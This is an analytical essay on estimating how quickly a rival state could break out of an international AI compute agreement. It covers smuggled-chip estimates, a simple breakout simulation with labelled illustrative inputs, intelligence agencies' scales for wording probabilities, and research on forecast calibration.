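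The group's median estimate was that China might divert about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, in a scenario with about 200 million in the world. This figure does not account for detection. Some covert projects would be found in their first year, so the expected amount still running after that is smaller. The estimate also assumes the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. It would be higher if American record-keeping were careless or if China had a head start of more than a year. The published interval does not show how much team members disagreed.

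Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, written by a contributor to the scenario, reports the group's conclusion that a covert project using the untraced 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The formula shows how it could take that long, even though AI Futures Project members write that superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030, a year after the deal. The median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents is about 0.75% of the scenario's world total, or 6% of a programme with OpenAI's share. At e = 0.78, the covert project takes nine times as long as the leader, and longer if its stock of chips never grows. At e = 0.3, it takes only 2.3 times as long. The plan's protection against covert breakout therefore depends heavily on e, which nobody has measured in a real covert programme.

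Production records give a rough ceiling on the number of hidden chips today. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, investigators can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the company that owns them, and could probably trace much of the rest. That would leave on the order of a million chips, about 5% of the total, unaccounted for. These chips are unlikely to all be in one place or under one government's control.

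### A worked case: smuggled chips in China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) shows how to simulate a hidden stock by estimating how many chips smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total twice, once from the supply end and once from the buyers' end.

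On the export side, indictments and press investigations describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. Almost nine-tenths of them come from two alleged schemes, one involving the server maker Supermicro and the other the cloud company Megaspeed. Epoch AI reduced these figures to allow for false allegations and for chips that never arrived, then scaled them up to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators had detected about a quarter of the diverted chips, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%, a range that by itself changes the total by a factor of eight.

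On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, it used a range of 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then added chips that bypass dealers.

| Epoch AI's estimate | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| From diversion | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| From resale | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
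| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

In its simulation, Epoch AI split 2025 into three periods because a temporary American ban on one type of chip had changed the market. Drawing each period's sales independently made the range for the whole year too narrow, because high draws in one period offset low draws in another. Epoch AI corrected this by adding a random shock that raised or lowered sales in all three periods together.

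The combined interval is narrower than either of the original two because Epoch AI averaged a draw from each estimate. Averaging makes sense if the errors in the two estimates are independent, but they may not be. Some cases appear in both sets of evidence, and reporters who missed a smuggling network at one end could also have missed it at the other. Analysts who thought one of the two estimates was right but didn't know which would instead draw from one or the other at random. If both are treated as lognormal and equally likely to be right, the interval runs from about 200,000 to 1.9 million, a nearly tenfold range instead of a fivefold one.

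Two earlier estimates, by the Center for a New American Security and the newsletter ChinaTalk, overlap with Epoch AI's. The overlap is weaker support than agreement between independent estimates would be, because ChinaTalk started from the Center's figures and Epoch AI borrowed part of its resale model from them. Customs records offer a more independent clue. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

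The median of 660,000 would be about a third of all China's AI computing power, and between a fifth and a third of what OpenAI used. But many buyers own these chips, and a government would have to gather them to use them in one programme, so the estimate is better evidence of how many chips can go missing than of how many a covert programme would have.

### The pace of AI progress

Recent measurements of AI progress mostly point to shorter breakout times. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The slightly older trend that Ho and colleagues measured corresponds to a doubling every four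 to five months. If a breakout ends when the rival has an AI with a time horizon eight times as long as its best model has now, the three doublings required would take about 11 months at the newer pace and 12 to 15 at the older one.

AI systems are causing some of this acceleration. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI helps with the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic invited METR in but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Analysts judging a secret programme in another country will have less access, so they will have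 to use wider ranges.

It is unclear how much of this speed-up a covert programme would share. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that research has become about twice as fast without a shortage of computing power holding it back. This counts against the strongest claims that experiments are the bottleneck, but Davidson still thinks computing power could become a bottleneck later. If so, the largest programmes would get most of the benefit from automated research, and a covert programme would fall further behind them.

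The meaning of a chip count also changes as algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a training run that needs 60,000 chips today would need about 10,000 a year from now. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a limit one hundredth of that figure. At sixfold a year, a run at the treaty limit could match one of today's 10²⁶-operation runs in about 2.6 years. A treaty that slowed research would delay this, and methods that work only at large scale would help a run at the limit less.

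Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to train a given model, so an inspector who knows exactly how many chips a rival has hidden still doesn't know what the rival can do with them. The count is still useful because researchers need chips to find better algorithms, and Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Better algorithms therefore don't necessarily reduce e, which also depends on how many experiments a programme can run.

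### Running the simulation

A small simulation of a covert breakout can put these pieces together. It adds a set-up delay, D, to the earlier formula, and divides the research time by A, the combined speed-up from leaks, new algorithms and AI assistance:

breakout time = D + W × r^(−e) ÷ A

The inputs below are invented and initially treated as independent. The last column shows how much each input contributes to the variance of the logarithm of research time.

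| Input | Median | 80% interval | Share of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's time to the finish line (W) | 4 months | 2–8 months | 37% |
| Dependence on computing power (e) | 0.5 | 0.3–0.7 | 32% |
| Share of the leader's computing power (r) | 4% | 1.6–10% | 16% |
| Speed-up from leaks, algorithms and AI (A) | 1.8 | 1.2–2.7 | 13% |
| Set-up delay (D) | 1 month | 0.5–2 months | not part of research time |

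(The remaining 2% comes from r and e acting together.)

Two draws with no extreme values can give very different breakout times. In one, W is 5 months, r is 3%, e is 0.6, A is 1.5 and D is 1.5 months. The multiplier is then 8.2, research takes 27 months, and the breakout takes almost 29. In another, W is 3 months, r is 7%, e is 0.4, A is 2 and D is 0.7 months, and the breakout takes 5 months.

Over many draws, the median is about 12 months and the 80% interval runs from 4.7 to 36 months. The illustrative estimate is a lognormal curve close to this result, with an interval from 4 to 36 months. The simulation produces fewer very short breakouts than the curve does because every draw includes some set-up delay, however fast the research goes.

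As with the stacked worst case, the inputs probably aren't independent. If the logarithms of r and A have a correlation of 0.5, the interval widens to 4.5–39 months. The change is small because A contributes little to the spread here, but a correlation between W and A could matter more.

If inspectors learned exactly how many chips the rival had hidden, and it was the 4% they expected, the 80% interval would narrow only to between 5.1 and 32 months. Learning that e was exactly 0.5 would narrow it slightly more, to between 5.5 and 29 months. Reducing the number of hidden chips would help much more than counting them. If better controls cut r from 4% to 1%, the multiplier at e = 0.5 would double from 5 to 10, as would the typical research time.

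If faster progress halved W and nothing else changed, the same method would give a median breakout time of about 6.5 months instead of 12.

Smooth ranges like these leave out sudden discoveries. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter argued that researchers will probably find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, which would make such a discovery less likely. An analyst can represent this disagreement as a small chance of a large jump. If the illustrative estimate includes a 5% chance of a breakthrough that makes breakout ten times as fast, the median falls only from 12 months to 11.3, but the 10th percentile falls from 4 months to 3.2 and the 1st percentile from 1.6 months to 0.6. The far lower end of the curve therefore depends mostly on a guess about breakthroughs.

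### Separate curves for open and covert breakout

Suppose the rival breaks out openly and combines all its declared data centres into one programme with four times the leader's computing power, so r is 400%. At e = 0.5, the multiplier is one half, so research that would take the leader 4 months takes the rival 2. With the same speed-up of 1.8 and no set-up delay, the median open breakout takes about 1.1 months, with an 80% interval of 0.5 to 2.6 months. These numbers are as invented as the others, but the formula normally produces a large gap between the open and covert routes.

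The design of the agreement affects the two routes differently, and a single curve would hide the trade-off between them. Larsen reports Tom Davidson's criticism that Plan A would build up "dry tinder", meaning large amounts of computing power that companies are barred from using for the most dangerous research but could quickly redirect to it if the agreement collapsed. More declared computing power makes an open breakout faster, but it can also make a covert breakout slower relative to the legal programmes, because the hidden stock becomes a smaller share of the total.

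Averaging the routes also produces a breakout time that fits neither. The midpoint between the medians of 1.1 and 12 months is about 6.5 months, by which time more than 99% of open breakouts would be over. Combining the full curves, with each route given an equal chance, is more careful but has a similar problem. On a logarithmic time scale, the combined curve has one peak near 1 month and another near 12, and its median of about 3 months falls in the dip between them. About 93% of open breakouts take less than 3 months and about 95% of covert ones take more, so a planner who treated 3 months as typical would be preparing for a rare case.

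The equal weights are also a problem because they build a judgement about the rival's intentions into the estimate. If analysts thought an open breakout had become less likely, the combined median would rise even though the rival could move just as fast as before.

A rival can also switch from a covert breakout to an open one. Suppose it has done half the research in secret when inspectors find the hidden site. Secrecy no longer helps it, so it moves the work to its declared data centres. On the invented figures, the remaining half would take less than three weeks. Analysts therefore also need to estimate how long a rival would take to finish in the open after being caught, and that time gets shorter the longer the covert work has gone unnoticed.

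## Stating the estimate in words, numbers and confidence levels

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies warned their government that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board that had approved the text, what odds the phrase meant. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the official had taken it to mean much lower odds. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the other board members, who had all agreed on the wording, then gave their own figures, which ranged from 20% to 80%.

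Analysts can spend months building a breakout curve and then lose most of the information in it when they write the summary. A minister will probably read one paragraph and never see the simulation.

Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Maxwell Foster, tried to standardize the vocabulary. They first attached odds to eleven phrases, then decided the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. Their second attempt began with the numbers and had five grades. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take 6 points, "probable" meant 75%, give or take 12, and "chances about even" meant 50%, give or take 10. "Probably not" meant 30%, give or take 10, and "almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take 5. They reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned writers from strengthening it with words like "serious".

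The scale had gaps between its grades, and the illustrative 15% chance of a breakout within five months falls between the two lowest. The stronger resistance came from colleagues whom Kent called the "poets". They thought a writer on such matters could convey only a general sense, and that precise definitions gave language a false exactness. Kent admitted they had a point, since many readers would miss a carefully chosen term however strictly the writer used it. A survey from the same period, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions.

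### The American and British scales

Official probability scales became common only after the intelligence failure that led to the 2003 Iraq war. Dhami and Mandel report in *Words or numbers?* (2021) that nearly all the intelligence organisations that then adopted rules for communicating probability chose a fixed list of words tied to numerical ranges. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets out the American list in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The British government's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment sets out its list, the Probability Yardstick, in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

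| US term | US range | UK term | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0% to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
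| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to under 100% |

Adjacent American ranges share endpoints, so a boundary value such as 20% belongs to two terms. The British ranges have gaps, including one at exactly 50%. The two scales differ most just below even odds, where an American analyst would call a 40% chance "unlikely" and a British analyst would call it a "realistic possibility", which sounds much more like a warning. Two allies monitoring the same AI agreement could therefore appear to disagree even when their estimates are identical.

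On the illustrative estimate, an attempted breakout has a 21% chance of finishing within six months. Under the American rules, that is "unlikely". On the British yardstick, 21% falls in the gap between "highly unlikely" and "unlikely". The ranges are approximate, so an analyst would probably round down to "highly unlikely".

"Unlikely" also covers a 45% chance. On the illustrative curve, the American term is correct for any deadline from 5.8 to 10.8 months, so a planner who reads that breakout is unlikely before the response takes effect can't tell whether it would still be unlikely if the response came months later. The term can also exaggerate a small change near a boundary. Shortening the deadline from 6 months to 5.5 lowers the chance only from 21% to 18%, but changes the term to "very unlikely". A reader who took the middle of each range would think the chance had dropped from 32.5%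 to 12.5%.

### Low confidence and low probability

Analytic confidence is a judgement of how good the evidence and reasoning behind a probability are. Under PHIA's guidance, analysts rate it high, moderate or low by considering the information they have, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is.

Confidence can be high when the probability is middling, and low when the probability is high. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) give the example of a fair coin. Most people would say with high confidence that it has a 50% chance of landing heads. An analyst with one doubtful informant might estimate, with low confidence, an 80% chance that the rival has a hidden data centre. This means that the next report could move the 80% a long way in either direction, not that the data centre probably doesn't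 exist.

Directive 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. Analysts also confuse them. The 2017 American assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election included a scale of probability terms, but Friedman, Baker and colleagues found that its key judgements used none of them. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had wanted to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". A reader can't tell whether the NSA thought this was less likely or only thought the evidence was weaker. National Intelligence University researchers also found unexplained confidence language in the 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring reviews of how well analysts expressed uncertainty, and the first version of Directive 203 followed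 in 2007.

Poorly known inputs widen the range of breakout times, so the range already reflects much of the weakness of the evidence. A planner who widened the 4-to-36-month interval further because the analysts had low confidence in it would count the same uncertainty twice. The confidence level is still useful because it indicates how far new evidence might move the whole curve. If one team estimates 4 to 36 months from a year of inspection records and another reaches the same estimate from a few satellite pictures, a new inspection report should normally change the second team's curve more.

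The probabilities don't need ranges. If analysts think the chance of breakout within six months is equally likely to be anywhere from 10% to 30%, a planner who has to decide today can use 20%, because the range and the single figure give the same expected value. Friedman, Baker and colleagues point out that a midpoint can replace a range of probabilities but not a range of quantities such as months. Replacing 4 to 36 months with 20 would hide the short breakouts that matter most.

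### How readers interpret the terms

Readers may not interpret probability terms as a published scale defines them. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 members of the public eight sentences from American intelligence reports, each containing a term from Directive 203. One group saw only the words. A second could click to open the table of definitions, a third could see the term's numerical range by moving the mouse over it, and a fourth saw the range in brackets beside the term. Everyone then gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the report's writers meant.

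The experimenters scored each answer by how much it overlapped with the official range. If a reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 15%, the overlap with the official 5% to 20% was 10 points out of a combined span of 19, or 53%. The average overlap was 32% for people who saw only words and 66% for those who also saw the numbers in brackets. The clickable table and the mouse-over range helped much less. "Unlikely", the American term for a six-month breakout, produced the least consistent answers of the four terms tested.

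This way of scoring exaggerates the confusion. A reader who took "unlikely" to mean 25% to 30% would be inside the official range but score only 20%, because the answer is narrower than the directive's range. A later paper, *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, therefore reanalysed the answers with a more lenient measure. It still treats the experiment as evidence that the directive fails to produce the shared understanding that national security requires. The comparison between groups is more reliable than the absolute scores, since the same strict rule applied to everyone.

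Research on climate reports supports the same conclusion. The psychologist David Budescu has repeatedly tested the list of terms used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In one experiment, which Wintle and colleagues describe, readers' answers matched the official meaning 40% of the time when the numbers were in the sentence and 27% when readers had a link to the definitions. They opened the link only about one time in eight. An annex explaining the terms in a breakout estimate would probably work no better for a busy minister.

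In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues repeated the work with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. They found that people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, adding numbers helped most with the most extreme terms, doubling the share of answers that fitted the guidelines. Numbers are therefore useful at the short end of a breakout curve, where the probabilities are low and a reader might take "very unlikely" to mean well over 20%.

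Most of the climate readers still interpreted the terms differently from their official meanings when the numbers were given in brackets. In an article by Verma, Howgego and Padma for the news site SciDev.Net, Budescu suggested that some people couldn't entirely set aside their own views of how likely the events were. Officials will have strong views about a rival state too. *Communicating the uncertainty in estimated greenhouse gas emissions from agriculture* cites evidence that people also read the same term as a higher probability when it describes a severe outcome. Kent had the opposite worry, that calling an important 30% chance "unlikely" would make it sound more negligible than the writer meant. An analyst can't correct for both effects by choosing a different word, because they work in opposite directions and their size will vary from reader to reader.

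One remedy is to fit the definitions to the readers. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built scales from the numbers that people already associated with each term, and readers understood these better than the official American, British and climate scales. But a better definition of "unlikely" would still cover a range. Budescu (2016) advised the climate panel to let authors print a narrower range beside a term, such as "likely (65–75%)", when the evidence supports it, and a breakout estimate could use the same format.

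### The accuracy lost by rounding

Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested whether replacing percentages with words like "unlikely" loses information. Kent's poets could argue that it doesn't, because nobody can tell a 25% chance from a 40% one. The study used 888,328 percentage forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a given date. The researchers replaced each percentage with the middle of its verbal range and checked how much the forecasters' Brier scores, which measure the squared gap between forecast and outcome, got worse.

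| Scale used for rounding | Average loss, all forecasters | Average loss, best 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 203 (seven terms) | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Three confidence levels | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two categories, likely and unlikely | 31.4% | 562% |

The losses for the best forecasters look enormous partly because their errors were already so small. For forecasters in general, using Directive 203's seven ranges reduced accuracy very little, so this study gives only a modest reason to prefer numbers to a full set of terms. It is much stronger evidence against using confidence levels in place of probabilities or saying only that something is likely.

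The average forecast was for 76 days ahead, while a breakout estimate may be for three years ahead. The researchers did not test whether people can make such fine distinctions over several years. Their data also don't justify reporting a chance as exactly 21%. Even the best forecasters could, on average, reliably sort their judgements into only about 11 grades, each about nine percentage points wide. Left to themselves, the volunteers gave a multiple of five percentage points about three-quarters of the time. Rounding 21% to "about 20%" therefore loses little of what the analysts know.

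In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst proposes four probability ranges instead of seven, because analysts find seven cumbersome and, in the author's experience of thousands of assessments, rarely apply the official framework. The complaint is fair, but merging ranges would discard more information. Friedman, Baker and colleagues didn't test a four-part scale, but their result for a three-part scale suggests that the loss could be considerable. If analysts spend a meeting choosing between "likely" and "very likely", writing "about 80%" would settle the matter with less effort.

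A vague phrase can also mislead someone making a single decision, which is a different problem from a loss in average accuracy. Before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance", which he took as favourable odds. If they had given him the number, Kennedy would have known that they expected the plan to fail.

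### Whether numbers mislead

PHIA uses words because readers might think percentages are more precise than they are, since most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data. The American Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts in 2015 that it did not condone percentages in its products. A breakout estimate seems especially open to this objection. The 21% looks scientific because it comes from a computer simulation, but the simulation's inputs were people's guesses.

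Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested two fears behind the objection. One is that numbers make decision makers too bold. The researchers gave 208 officials at the National War College, mostly American military officers, three invented proposals: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces. In the hostage case, for example, some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the site, while others read that the chance was 65%. Another 199 officials at a second military school read only the hostage case, and 1,458 members of the public took the survey online.

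Support for action did not rise in any group that saw numbers. It fell by 0.45 points on a seven-point scale among the public, and from 5.33 to 4.52 in the second group of officials. At the War College it fell by 0.1, which could easily be chance. People who saw numbers were also more willing to wait for further information. In the second group of officials, support for delay rose from 3.14 to 4.11.

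This is reassuring if the danger is a hasty strike against a suspected data centre, but less so for an agreement in which waiting can be the worse mistake. If numbers led officials to demand another month of proof, detection would take a month longer. The experiment can't show whether the extra caution was wise, and Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser say that it may not always be.

The other fear is that analysts do worse when they have to think in numbers, and the objectors were partly right. The War College officials and 1,561 members of the public answered 35 questions about foreign affairs, either in percentages or with seven standard terms. Officials who used percentages scored 14% worse than those who used words. They chose answers near 0% and 100% too often, and their estimates averaged 26 percentage points from even odds, compared with 19 for officials who used words. Other ways of converting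 the terms into numbers for scoring reduced the score gap to 6% or 8%. The worst-performing quarter of the officials also accounted for much of the gap, and the difference was not significant among officials who did better than the median.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser cite research in which an hour of training markedly reduced this kind of overcertainty. Training matters for a breakout estimate because analysts give numerical ranges for the simulation's inputs. If they are too sure of each input, the final interval will be too narrow, and putting the result into words afterwards won't widen it. Only comparing many judgements with outcomes can establish whether analysts' ranges are wide enough, because a single miss may be bad luck, as Friedman (2025) explains in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*.

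Collins and Mandel (2019) found in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* that verbal probabilities convey an implied recommendation more clearly than they convey the probability, while numbers convey the probability more clearly. "Breakout within six months is unlikely" can mislead an official because it sounds like advice not to worry. "There is about a 20% chance" leaves the official to decide how worrying that is. Numbers made forecasters more credible when an event they had given a low probability then happened, but less credible when it didn't.

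Numbers also make disagreement visible. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, analysts differed over whether he was in the compound they were watching. KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014) reports that the CIA's deputy director put the chance at 60% and some other analysts at 40%. President Obama later called it a "55-45 situation". With these figures, everyone in the room knew that the analysts disagreed and by how much, though the decision was still not easy. The members of the board that approved the Yugoslavia estimate were three times as far apart but didn't know they disagreed.

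### A fuller statement of breakout time

Suppose the analysts write, "It is unlikely that the rival could break out within six months." "Unlikely" covers a wide range, and the sentence also doesn't make clear whether the estimate includes the chance that the rival tries. If the probability of an attempt over the next year is 10%, another invented figure, there is about a 2% chance that the rival makes an attempt in that year and finishes within six months of deciding to. The American term for that is "almost no chance". Two analysts with identical beliefs could therefore describe the same danger as "unlikely" or as "almost no chance", depending on which question they thought they were answering.

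The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* describes how the British government assesses terrorism and other deliberate threats. Assessors weigh an attacker's intent against its capability and then give one likelihood score. A single score makes it easy to rank many threats, but treaty inspections have to be fast enough to detect an attempt if one happens, however unlikely it was.

A better statement for a covert breakout might read as follows, with every figure illustrative:

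> If the rival decided today to break the agreement in secret, the chance that it would have an AI able to automate AI research is about 10% within 4 months (very unlikely), 20% within 6 months (unlikely), 50% within 12 months (roughly even), 80% within 24 months (likely) and 90% within 36 months (very likely). The chance that the rival will make that decision in the coming year, judged separately, is about 10% (very unlikely). The timing assumes that the leading programme would need about four months to reach the same point, that the rival's hidden chips provide about 4% of that programme's computing power, and that nobody discovers a method that makes the work ten times as fast. Confidence in the timing is low, mainly because nobody has measured how much a shortage of chips slows a covert programme. Confidence in the probability of an attempt is also low, because it rests on few reports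 about the rival's leaders. If the rival stole a model that halved the remaining research, the median would fall from 12 months to about 6.5. Evidence that the hidden chips provided 10% of the leader's computing power would reduce it to about 8 months, and evidence that they provided only 1% would raise it to about 23. An open breakout would be much faster and has a separate estimate.

The estimate uses the American terms because Directive 203 requires them, and gives numbers beside them because few readers look up a definition. The 20% and 80% are rounded from 21% and 79%, which fall in the "unlikely" and "likely" ranges. Five dates are enough for an official to see roughly how the risk grows and to find the line closest to the time detection and response would take.

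The condition comes in the same sentence as the probabilities so that nobody can easily quote one without the other. Otherwise, a breakout figure could easily end up on a slide without its condition. Kent's office faced a similar problem when it had to estimate how a country might divide a future stock of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. The office feared that its tables would become separated from the warnings in the text, so it printed a notice in red across the tables, forbidding anyone to use them without the warnings.

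Both countries' rules support the paragraph on assumptions. Directive 203 requires analysts to state an assumption when an argument depends on it, to explain what follows if it is wrong, and, where appropriate, to name the indicators that would alter the judgement. Under PHIA's common analytical standards, analysts should also separate judgements based on information from those based only on assumptions. Neither rule requires analysts to give the effect of each indicator in months, but doing so shows inspectors which discoveries would matter most and makes it harder for analysts to explain away an inconvenient one later.

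Directive 203 also tells analysts to say how a new judgement differs from the previous one. If estimates were stated only in words, a large change could go unreported. For example, if faster AI progress doubled the chance of breakout within six months from 21% to 42%, the American term would be "unlikely" in both estimates.

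## Testing whether the ranges are calibrated

A 10% chance that breakout takes less than 4 months is useful to a planner only if things the analysts call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) defines this match, called calibration, over many judgements. If analysts give 80% intervals for 100 quantities, about 80 should contain the true value, with about ten true values below their intervals and about ten above.

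A useful range must be narrow as well as calibrated. An interval from one day to one century would almost certainly contain the rival's breakout time, but it wouldn't help anyone decide how often to inspect. Forecasters call the narrowness of a range its sharpness. A good range is as sharp as the evidence allows while still containing the true value as often as its stated probability implies.

### Two scoring rules

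The Brier score tests a single probability by squaring the gap between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. The illustrative estimate gives a 21% chance that an attempted breakout takes less than six months. If the breakout takes longer, the score is 0.21², or 0.044. If it takes less time, the score is 0.79², or 0.624.

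Squaring the gap makes the rule "proper", meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they state what they believe. An analyst who believes the probability is 21% expects a score of 0.166 for saying 21%, 0.21 for saying zero and 0.25 for saying 50%. Without the squaring, the same analyst would do best by saying zero, with an expected score of 0.21 compared with 0.33 for saying 21%.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) tests a whole distribution. It compares the forecast's cumulative curve with a step that jumps from 0 to 100% at the true time, squares the gap at each point and adds up the squares over all the months. For example, a rough version of the illustrative estimate gives a 25% chance of exactly 4 months, 50% of 12 and 25% of 36. If the breakout takes 6 months, that forecast's CRPS is 5 months.

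| Months | Forecast curve | Step at the true time | Squared gap | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 | 25% | 0% | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| 6 to 12 | 25% | 100% | 0.5625 | 3.375 |
| 12 to 36 | 75% | 100% | 0.0625 | 1.5 |

The total is 5 months. A forecast of exactly 12 months scores 6, because the CRPS of a single figure is the size of its error. The full illustrative curve scores 4.3. A vaguer curve with the same median and an 80% interval from 1 to 144 months scores 10, so the rule also rewards sharpness.

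The CRPS, when measured in months, penalizes surprises at the long end most. The illustrative curve scores 5.7 if breakout takes 4 months and 15 if it takes 36, although a planner has more to fear from a 4-month breakout. Evaluators can treat early and late surprises alike by scoring the logarithm of the time, or they can score only the part of the curve before, say, 12 months. Both versions are still proper, as long as the evaluators choose one before they know the outcome.

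### Ranges for quantities are usually too narrow

When people give ranges for unknown quantities, the truth falls outside far too often. In a 1969 experiment by Alpert and Raiffa, quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), twice as many true values fell outside people's 50% ranges as inside. In experiments reviewed by Lichtenstein and colleagues, between 20% and 50% of true values fell outside people's 98% ranges, instead of 2%.

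Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, found that people's ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as their knowledge justified. If the illustrative interval were this narrow on a logarithmic scale, it would contain the truth 39% of the time instead of 80%. In that case, the chance of a breakout in under 4 months would be about 30%, three times what the analysts had told the planner.

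Expertise may not improve calibration much. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked information technology professionals and university students for ranges about both the technology industry and the students' own university, so each group was expert in one subject and novice in the other. The experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth, but experts and novices were about equally overconfident.

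How people are asked for a range matters more. In one experiment, people's 80% intervals contained the true value 39% of the time when they gave the whole interval at once, and 57% of the time when they gave the lower and upper limits as two separate judgements. Analysts estimating the inputs to a breakout simulation should therefore estimate the 10th and 90th percentiles separately, although the ranges in the experiment were still much too narrow with this method.

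Practice with quick feedback may improve calibration. Lichtenstein and colleagues cite evidence that weather forecasters are not overconfident in their temperature ranges, though they could not tell whether training, experience or the subject matter explained this. Forecasters learn the next day whether a range was right, while an analyst estimating breakout time may never find out.

### Yes-or-no forecasts do better

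Intelligence analysts have a much better record on yes-or-no questions. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit's reports between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had given a numerical probability for each forecast, and most forecasts looked no more than about a year ahead. In 94% of cases, the probability was on the right side of 50%. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074. Someone who always gave the percentage of such events that happened would have scored 0.240.

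The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they called 75% likely, for example, tended to happen more than 75% of the time. They were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policy. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), the same researchers later examined 3,622 forecasts. They again found very good calibration with some underconfidence among the 2,013 forecasts whose verbal probabilities they could turn into numbers.

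Soll and Klayman found that people were much more overconfident when they gave ranges than when they chose between two answers. An analyst who is unsure about a yes-or-no question can say 50%, but one who is unsure about a quantity has to judge how far off the estimate might be, and people are bad at that. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that breakout ranges are probably too wide.

Applying a correction meant for one kind of forecast to the other could do harm. Mandel and Barnes showed that pushing the Canadian forecasts towards 0% and 100% cut their average distance from perfect calibration from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. In a simplified version that used only the unit's own scale, 25% became 10%, and 10% became zero. Applying that correction to the illustrative estimate would reduce the chance of a breakout in under 4 months to zero. Mandel and Tetlock argue in *Correcting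 Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that blanket warnings against overconfidence may make analysts underconfident, and that training should start by measuring which way analysts err.

The Good Judgment Project, the tournament behind the study of rounded probabilities, tested ways of improving yes-or-no forecasts. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 participants made on 199 events over two years. Participants forecast more accurately when they had training in probabilistic reasoning, worked in teams that discussed their reasons, and updated their forecasts often.

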